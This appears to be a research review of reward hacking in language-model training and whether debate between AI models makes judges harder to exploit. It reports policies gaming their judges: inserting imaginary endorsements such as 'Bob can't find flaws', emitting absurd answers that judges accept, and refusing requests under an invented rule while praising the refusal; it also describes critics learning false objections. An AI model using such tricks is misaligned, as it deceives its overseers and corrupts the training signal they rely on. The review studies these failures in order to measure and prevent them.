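# Whether debate opponents and subclaim questions make AI judges harder to exploit than fixed reward models

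## Fixed judges, debate opponents and subclaim questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In chess, the rules supply the score. No such rules exist for summaries, medical advice or research plans, so each output has to be judged, and training a language model requires far more judgments than people have time to give. Developers usually collect pairs of outputs, ask people which output in each pair they prefer, and fit a second model to their choices. This second model, the *reward model*, reads an output and returns a number, which is used as the reward for training the first model, called the *policy*.

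A newer variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the reward model with a general-purpose language model, which gives a verdict on each output. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural for developers to use one generation of model to supervise the training of the next. The *judge* is the human or machine that gives the verdict, and a *fixed judge* is one that stays unchanged while the policy trains.

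Every judge makes mistakes. Training reinforces a high-scoring output equally whether or not it deserves the score, so with enough training a policy drifts toward outputs that the judge overrates. Winning reward this way is called *judge hacking*. The resulting pattern, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called *overoptimization*.

One proposed defence is debate, in which a second model earns reward for attacking the output before the judge scores it. Some versions also let the debaters break an argument into pieces or question its author directly. Researchers disagree about whether these additions stop models from exploiting the judge or only lead them to exploit its other errors.

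### Overoptimization against a fixed judge

The standard method for measuring overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Its models are small by current standards, but researchers still use the design. Tracking how true quality falls as the reward score rises would require many expensive human ratings, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model.

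They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To compare the two, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved from the initial policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one seldom produced. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so that keeping the best of 1,000 outputs amounts to about 5.9 units (nats) and the best of 60,000 to about 10. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

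Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The initial policy has a score of zero, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is how fast optimization raises the gold score at first, and β is how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola whose slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the policy is no better than at the start. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement-learning curve also peaks, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and bends down more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

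One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48), a description of a tornado from 100 (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and a pothole from 30,000 (gold 0.55). Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages. The gold model can also be wrong, as when it rated the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues list the gap between their gold labels and what people actually want as the main thing their setup leaves out.

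Random error alone would not produce the downturn. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. Expected quality then rises with the proxy score at the rate Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected quality. Selection improves quality by less than the score increases, but more selection never lowers expected quality. For the curve to fall, errors must get larger among the answers that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has seen only ordinary answers, where longer ones happened to be better, and then has to score extremely long ones. They attribute most of β to failures of this kind. A larger policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) peaked at almost the same distance, but they considered none of their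 models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

Developers can improve a fixed judge with a larger proxy or more labels, both of which raised the gold score in 2022, but the returns on labels diminish fast. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. The best attainable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Across the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by only about 40 percent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 also fits methods that train the policy directly from preference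 pairs, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is, and Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can measure accuracy on tasks without an answer key. Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that k rounds of this would add βd log k to the final gold score of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. But fresh labels only help if the labellers can tell good outputs from bad ones. When the policy knows more than they do, the new labels contain the same kind of error as the old ones.

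### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses this last situation. It proposes using a second model, as capable as the first, to help the judge. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

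Many later experiments assign the two debaters opposing answers. Others use a lopsided version, in which a *proposer* gives an answer and a *critic* earns reward for defeating it. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, for instance, one model plays both roles. The judge votes eight times on each exchange, the proposer receives the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.

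The original paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. The proposer says Alaska. The critic says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. The proposer replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the critic answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each side uses its turn on the point it thinks is decisive, so beaches, prices and weather never come up. A proposer who switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, because Bali was then a good enough reply to Alaska. The full case for the right answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it.

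Their example about prime numbers shows most clearly how a path can end in something checkable. The proposer claims that a certain number of primes lie below some huge x. No judge can count them, so the proposer must also say how many lie below x/2. This splits the claim into two *subclaims*, smaller statements that the argument depends on and the critic can dispute separately. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the critic names it. The proposer then splits that half again. About twenty rounds narrow a range of a million to one number. The judge checks whether that number is prime and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

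The critic in this story has to know which half is wrong, not just that the total is wrong. *Locating* a flaw here means naming the particular step that fails. An *obfuscated argument* has a false conclusion, but neither debater can feasibly locate the faulty step.

Subclaims also let an evasive proposer change what a word means from one branch of the argument to the next. *Cross-examination* counters this by having the opponent ask the proposer a direct question. Ideally, the question goes to a copy that has not seen the later exchanges and so cannot fit its answer to them. The judge then holds the proposer to that answer.

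The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that it helps to hold a debater to a claim. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, then kept it fixed as the judge. Two debaters, which used tree search and had no training, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when it did not. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2 percent against 59.7.

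Debate removed most of the judge's errors in this experiment. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered, while the lies that survived debate were concentrated on 8s and 9s. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rules, which let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

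### What each setup selects

The difference between the two ways of training comes down to one extra operation. Write J(a) for the score that a fixed judge gives to answer a on its own, between 0 and 1. Training against that judge pushes the policy toward

the answer a that maximizes J(a).

Now let the critic reply with a critique c, and write J(a, c) for the score once the judge has read both. The proposer receives J(a, c) and the critic 1 − J(a, c), so the critic's best reply is whatever makes J(a, c) smallest. A proposer that expects this reply does best with

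the answer a that maximizes min over c of J(a, c).

The formal literature uses the same payoffs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one player receives the probability that the judge accepts and the other receives one minus that probability. Irving and colleagues compare ordinary reinforcement learning with debate for a judge that answers only yes or no. In reinforcement learning, the model looks for an x that the judge accepts, while in a two-turn debate it needs an x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent gives. More turns add more alternations of this kind, and debaters can use them to argue over subclaims. In theory, with perfect play and enough turns, a judge with limited computing power can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Checking answers without an opponent reaches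 only NP. Perfect play is a strong assumption, and Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy.

The minimum in the formula is taken over everything the critic could write, true or false, so the "best critique" is the one that lowers the score most. Whether damaging critiques are also correct depends entirely on the judge.

If the critic may stay silent, its best reply never raises an answer's score above J(a). Debate can therefore change the ranking only by lowering some answers' scores more than others. An answer's *drop* is J(a) minus its score after the best critique. A correct answer overtakes a wrong one if the wrong answer's drop exceeds the correct answer's drop by more than the wrong answer's original lead.

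In a hypothetical case, a policy can give three answers to the same hard question. The first is correct. The second contains a flaw that the critic can point to and the judge can see. The third is also wrong, but neither the critic nor the judge can find the faulty step.

| Answer (all numbers invented) | Judge alone | After the best critique | If a false critique also works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
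| Visible flaw | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flaw nobody can locate | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fixed judge picks the answer with the visible flaw, scoring it 0.90 and the correct answer 0.70. Debate lowers those scores to 0.20 and 0.60, but the highest score then goes to a third answer, whose flaw nobody can locate. The policy has moved to an error that no critic can catch, because objecting that "something in here must be wrong" lowers that answer's score by only 0.05.

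That outcome depends on the policy producing such an answer. If it never does, the correct answer wins at 0.60 against 0.20, and debate works as its inventors hoped. A good result on tasks where hidden flaws are rare is therefore weak evidence about tasks where they are common. Training also cannot reinforce a correct answer that the policy never tries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists, among its necessary assumptions, a guarantee that debaters will not avoid certain high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

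The right-hand column changes one entry. The correct answer's score falls to 0.15 because the critic has found a false objection that the judge believes. Even without the answer with the hidden flaw, the visibly flawed answer now beats the correct one, 0.20 to 0.15, although the critic has honestly exposed its flaw. The critic's most effective honest objection to the correct answer earned it a reward of 0.40. The false objection earns 0.85, more than the 0.80 it gets for exposing a real flaw, so training will teach the critic to make the false objection, which is another case of judge hacking.

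### Two hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that an opponent and subclaim questions neutralize overoptimization. An opponent that improves along with the policy would find the flaws that the policy's training would otherwise exploit, subclaims would reduce each dispute to something the judge can check, and cross-examination would keep the proposer from changing its story. The judge's scores for wrong answers would then drop much further than its scores for right ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind put more hope in debate than in weak-to-strong generalisation, which relies on a strong model to generalise well from a weaker supervisor's labels, and gave debate's theoretical properties as their current reason.

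The rival hypothesis is that debate opponents and subclaim questions shift overoptimization elsewhere. The judge still makes the same errors, and now two players have an incentive to find them. Obvious flaws in the policy's answers give way to false critiques that the judge believes, or to arguments whose flaws neither the critic nor the judge can find.

Neither a rising reward nor a critic that often wins shows whether the additions neutralize overoptimization or shift it. Testing this requires comparing the judge's verdicts with the truth. Kenton and colleagues do so with the Matthews correlation coefficient, here called *judge MCC*, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance. It falls when the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, so it can reveal hacking by either player. Judge MCC should hold steady during training if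 the additions neutralize overoptimization and fall if they shift it. If it falls, counting the two kinds of error shows where the exploitation moved. Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept the judge accurate for much longer than training without a critic, but they still think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

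## Fixed judges under reinforcement learning without an opponent

The 2022 overoptimization curves came from small reward models. Many language models now used as judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, which usually makes them more accurate on judging benchmarks. This does not necessarily make them harder to exploit, because benchmarks contain mostly ordinary outputs and a policy can learn to produce unusual ones during training.

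### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge experiment with judges of this kind. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored outputs from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and how precisely they followed instructions. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then were rewarded for matching its scores. Each judge stayed fixed while it supplied the reward for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 training steps.

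Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but by the end of training the gold judge rated them poorly, much as in 2022. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy, a common safeguard, did not prevent the decline either.

Liu and colleagues' measurements count against the obvious explanation, that the judges were inaccurate. They compared each judge's scores with the gold judge's on a held-out set using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

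| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Policies hacked the judge with the best agreement even though it had rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each task. The gold judge gave high ratings to policies trained against the judge with the worst agreement. These results depended on whether a judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and from how much of it. Policies hacked judges trained on very brief reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, more severely than those trained on about 200 tokens, and judges that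 reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens produced the best results.

The held-out set came from the same collection of outputs as the training data, which may explain the result. A judge that has learned only the gold judge's verdicts can reproduce them well on familiar outputs, then stop agreeing with the gold judge once the policy produces something new. Learning the reasoning behind the verdicts probably keeps the two in agreement for longer.

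Some of those conclusions were wrong. The gold scores of policies trained on reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one such policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them followed the same pattern. The policy refused the user's request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text praising the quality of the refusal. The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative outputs, because the researchers had seen some in a pilot. Several rewrites of the instructions aimed at this trick also failed to stop it.

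The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares a model's outputs with a baseline model's. The Llama policy won about 90 percent of its comparisons in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5, and 39 percent on a set of difficult prompts. A policy trained on a judge that compared pairs of outputs did even better with similar tricks. The policies built on the other two models did not do as well, so the outcome depends partly on the starting policy. Judges stronger than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, may resist this trick.

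This result shows a weakness in the gold-judge method. For the reasoning judges, the gap between the training score and the gold score closed because the small judge had inherited errors from the large one and the policy exploited both together. Judged by the curves alone, the training would have looked like a success. An answer key cannot inherit a judge's errors in this way, which is a good reason to test debate by comparing verdicts with known answers rather than with a stronger model's opinion.

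### Which errors a policy finds

The gold judge's weakness existed before training began, yet the policy needed hundreds of steps to find it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied why a policy exploits some of a judge's errors before others. They used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge had to decide whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer, and a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, supplied the correct verdicts.

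Even with the reference answer in front of them, some language-model judges accept absurd responses as correct. Examples include a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare assertion that the answer is right. Lyu and colleagues examined 14 families of such responses. For each one they measured two quantities before training. The *propensity* p is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, which they estimated from 4,000 sampled responses. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is how often the judge accepts it, which they measured on 471 problems. If the policy generates N responses in each training step, then

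exposure = N × p × FPR

is the number of times per step that training can be expected to reward the pattern at the outset. In these experiments N was 256.

One run shows why both factors matter. The policy exploited the lone brace first, even though the judge accepted it on 69 percent of problems and accepted "Thought process:" 86 percent of the time. The policy produced the brace in 2.46 percent of its responses and "Thought process:" in only 0.66 percent, for exposures of 4.3 and 1.5.

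The researchers tested for exploitation every 10 training steps by having the policy answer 100 test problems twice. They recorded the share of these 200 outputs that fit a given pattern, were wrong, and were approved by the judge. They considered exploitation to have begun when this share was at least 5 percentage points above its value at step 0 in two consecutive tests. Measuring the rise from step 0 keeps the judge's existing mistakes from being counted as exploitation the policy learned in training.

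Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched model matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the absurd responses. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and these rates rotated between runs so that every pattern appeared at each rate. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained for 300 steps against one of seven fixed judges.

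Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and in 5 it ranked highest on neither false-positive rate nor propensity. Lyu and colleagues also scored each measure by the chance that it ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing would score 0.5. In the 24 runs they used for this test, exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and propensity 0.847.

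The researchers counted low ordinary accuracy in a judge as a sign of danger, but as a predictor of exploitation it scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a judge has only one accuracy figure, which is the same for every pattern. But accuracy was also a poor guide to which judges were safe to train against. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3 percent accuracy, in only one. They never exploited a third judge, which had 98.5 percent accuracy.

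All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. The training algorithm explains much of this. Both 2026 studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, which gives weights of about 1.9 and 0.7. When correct answers are scarce, a fake answer that the judge accepts is often the only response rewarded in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. This effect should be worst on questions that are hard for both the policy and the judge, which are the questions debate is meant for.

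In two runs, Lyu and colleagues tried patching a single error by adding a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure also doesn't predict everything that happens later. In six runs, a second pattern became common after the first. Each time, the judge accepted the second pattern more readily, and sometimes it replaced the first entirely.

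The control runs used the same fine-tuning without the absurd responses. Lyu and colleagues ran three of them on hard problems, against the judge they considered most vulnerable, and saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The judge still had the same flaws. Even if it had accepted every absurd response, the untouched model's exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern a policy exploited first.

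Unseeded policies are not necessarily safe. Exploitation began sooner in proportion to exposure, so low exposure may only delay it. If the researchers' fitted curve held far beyond their data, exploitation would begin at roughly 10,000 steps with an exposure of 0.03. The policies of Liu and colleagues were unseeded and still hacked their judges. They generated at least 1,024 outputs per step for up to 1,200 steps, at least 16 times as many as in a control run. Unlike the judges of Lyu and colleagues, which only accepted or rejected outputs, Liu and colleagues' judges gave graded scores, so training could reinforce a trick that was still half-formed.

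An error in a judge therefore matters only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. An audit of the judge alone can flag flaws that no policy will exploit in practice, and it can also pass a judge whose one serious flaw is close to what the policy already does. The evidence for the exact formula is narrow, since it comes from one small policy, 14 known patterns, and propensities that the researchers raised on purpose. But the underlying logic is hard to dispute, because training cannot reinforce an output that never occurs. The same logic applies to critics, since a false objection that would fool the judge does no harm until the critic makes it.

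### Repairing the judge instead

A fixed judge is a convenient but weak baseline for debate. A developer worried about overoptimization can repair the judge, and several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026.

The most direct fix is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the labeller and a 410-million-parameter policy. The gap between the trained reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point, but in later rounds they stayed positive at that distance. Most of the gain came by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant tested. Reward models did best when trained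 on the labels from all rounds together. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to recover, and policies did best when each round restarted from the original model.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, updated the reward model at every training step. Their method depends on a rule-based checker for mathematics that rejects many correct answers but seldom approves a wrong one. In their test, it approved 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, and rejected 204 other correct answers. The checker picks out a correct response, a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to tell the two apart. Hong and colleagues reported less hacking and a small gain of 0.54 percent in average accuracy for a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. The method needs a reference answer to every question, which debate is supposed to do without.

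Another approach is to find a reward model's flaws before the policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary to produce outputs that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human annotators confirmed about 79 percent of the attacks on the Nemotron-4-340B reward model, some of which were text without punctuation. The researchers then added around 1,000 of these outputs to the training data as examples of bad responses and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks.

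Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving over their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. This took about three times as much compute in total, at 672 GPU hours against 224. The peak score from a gold reward model, which the researchers used to measure quality, rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. The adversary finds errors only where the two reward models disagree, so it misses bad outputs that both score highly.

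The adversary resembles a debate critic, but it exposes errors in advance so that the judge can learn from them, whereas a critic objects to each output as the judge considers it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, proposed an approach between the two. They trained one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During the policy's training, the auditor reduced the reward for any output that looked like an exploit. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, but exploitation also spread between domains. A model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for flattery.

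Two further results are positive but harder to weigh. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained on hardened reward models stayed closer to the initial policy and that a language-model judge preferred their outputs. After what happened to GPT-4.1, a language-model judge's preference is weak evidence that hacking has stopped. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give cautious scores. They reported that a policy optimized against it still wrote good summaries, even with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. They tested this on one standard summarization dataset.

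Ensembles, which average the scores of several judges, are the oldest of these remedies, and their limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), ten judges cut the variance to 0.1σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges cut it only to 0.55σ², a smaller reduction than two independent judges would give. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5σ². The correlation could realistically be high, since developers often train judges on similar data.

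Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that disagreement between judges cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a certain kind of answer by the same amount, their scores are identical to the scores they would give if those answers really were that much better. Telling the two cases apart takes some outside signal of quality or an additional assumption about the errors. In experiments, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one alone. Taking the lowest score instead of the average helped with larger reward models, but it only approached the results of pooling all the labels.

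### The judge in debate experiments

Whether a fixed judge is a fair baseline for debate depends on whether people or an answer checker can reliably label the policy's outputs. If they can, debate should instead be compared with a judge that keeps learning from those labels, and it would have to do enough better to justify adding a second player. The experiments of Bukharin and colleagues and Hong and colleagues do not show whether it does, because neither group tested debate. If nobody can label the outputs reliably, the evidence for most of these repairs no longer applies, because the retraining experiments took their labels from a gold model that was correct by definition.

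Debate does not repair the judge either. In most debate experiments the judge is frozen, as in the studies above. When Kenton and colleagues compare debate with a single player trained against the same frozen judge, they are testing what the opponent adds. A fixed judge is the right control for this, because continually retraining it would make the opponent's effect harder to isolate. But if debate wins, we still know little about whether developers would have achieved more by putting the same effort into improving the judge. They could also do both, since the rules of debate don't require a frozen judge.

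A frozen judge's errors about critiques also persist for the whole run. If exposure works for critics as it did for policies, training will first reinforce false objections that the critic already sometimes makes and the judge tends to believe.

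## Google DeepMind's debate training with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test so far of what an opponent adds. They trained the same model against the same frozen judge with and without a critic, on mathematics problems whose known answers they kept out of the training. With a critic, the judge kept telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer during training, and the trained model ended up slightly better at mathematics. But the runs also differed in learning rate, which was a quarter as high for the debating model. The method also only worked with a word limit on the critic.

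### How the training worked

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same 2025 family. The problems came from a private collection and resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Half of the problems were for training and half for validation, and the results below come from the validation half. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

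In the single-player baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the judge also read one objection from a critic. A third kind of training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaced the judge with a program that compared the final answer with the answer key. The accuracy achieved with RLVR is an approximate upper bound on what training with a judge could achieve.

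The same model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Each player reasoned in private, at any length, and then wrote a response that the judge and the other player could see. The judge's eight votes then set both players' rewards. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

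For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random. It generated any earlier turn once, then sampled many versions of the chosen turn and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributed to learning, so about half of each batch trained the proposer and half trained the critic. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that they use the critic to make the training signal accurate and would discard its output at deployment, keeping only the proposer's solution.

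### What happened to the judge and the policy

Judge MCC combines the four possible results of a verdict. Write TP for the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN for correct answers it rejects, FP for wrong answers it accepts and TN for wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for MCC, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent and its MCC is 0.63. The policy then learns to make wrong answers look convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. MCC falls to 0.25, but accuracy falls only to 73 percent because most of the answers are correct.

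In the single-player runs, judge MCC fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then declined, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with small reward models. In debate, the reward rose less and judge MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy climbed more slowly, levelled off around 40 percent of the way through training, and did not decline afterwards.

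| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarize the peaks by saying that debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Using the unrounded figures, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

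The share of the gap that debate recovered is a ratio of two small differences, so small errors in either can change it a lot. If the true peak for RLVR, which had only one run, were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 66 percent of the gap. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the figure would be 23 percent.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they call such values overconfident. The calculation treats every sampled answer as independent, but several answers to one problem tend to be right or wrong together because some problems are harder than others. If this cut the effective number of samples to a quarter, which is only a guess, the probability would drop to about 93 percent. The calculation also ignores any differences between training runs beyond sampling noise. The three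 baseline runs were repeats with different random seeds, while the debate runs comprised one for each word limit and one with a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues justify pooling the debate runs by reporting that these runs behaved alike and varied about as much as the baseline runs.

The way Kenton and colleagues chose the peaks may also favour debate slightly. For each run, they used the validation answers to find the best checkpoint and reported accuracy around it. Debate's accuracy plateaued, while the baseline's peaked briefly and then fell, so debate had more chances for a lucky reading. Its two-point gain at the peak is therefore less certain than its advantage afterwards. They also consider lasting accuracy more important, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

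### How the players won

The single-player policy learned to cheat by adding passages in which an imaginary critic found no flaws or an imaginary judge approved the answer. Its prompt mentioned an opponent who would scrutinize the solution, and the judge's prompt mentioned a critic who would win if the answer was wrong, but the baseline had neither. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the policy's outputs contained this kind of impersonation, and by 60 percent almost all of them did. The policy also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

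One output dealt with a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many orders are possible for the letters still to be typed. The proposer counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might remain, found 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of letters 1 to 7 remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders in total. The proposer filled the rest of its response with imaginary endorsements, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts), and repeated the answer of 128, which the judge accepted.

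Late in debate training, the proposer no longer did this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. An imaginary critic's approval is probably less convincing when a real critic then objects. However, Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why. A filter for fake endorsements might have removed some of the baseline's disadvantage with little effort, but when Lyu and colleagues patched a single exploit, their policies soon learned another.

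The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had really skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won an occasional vote but seldom a majority. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic either to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution. The reward favored objecting with either prompt, so the trained critics behaved the same way.

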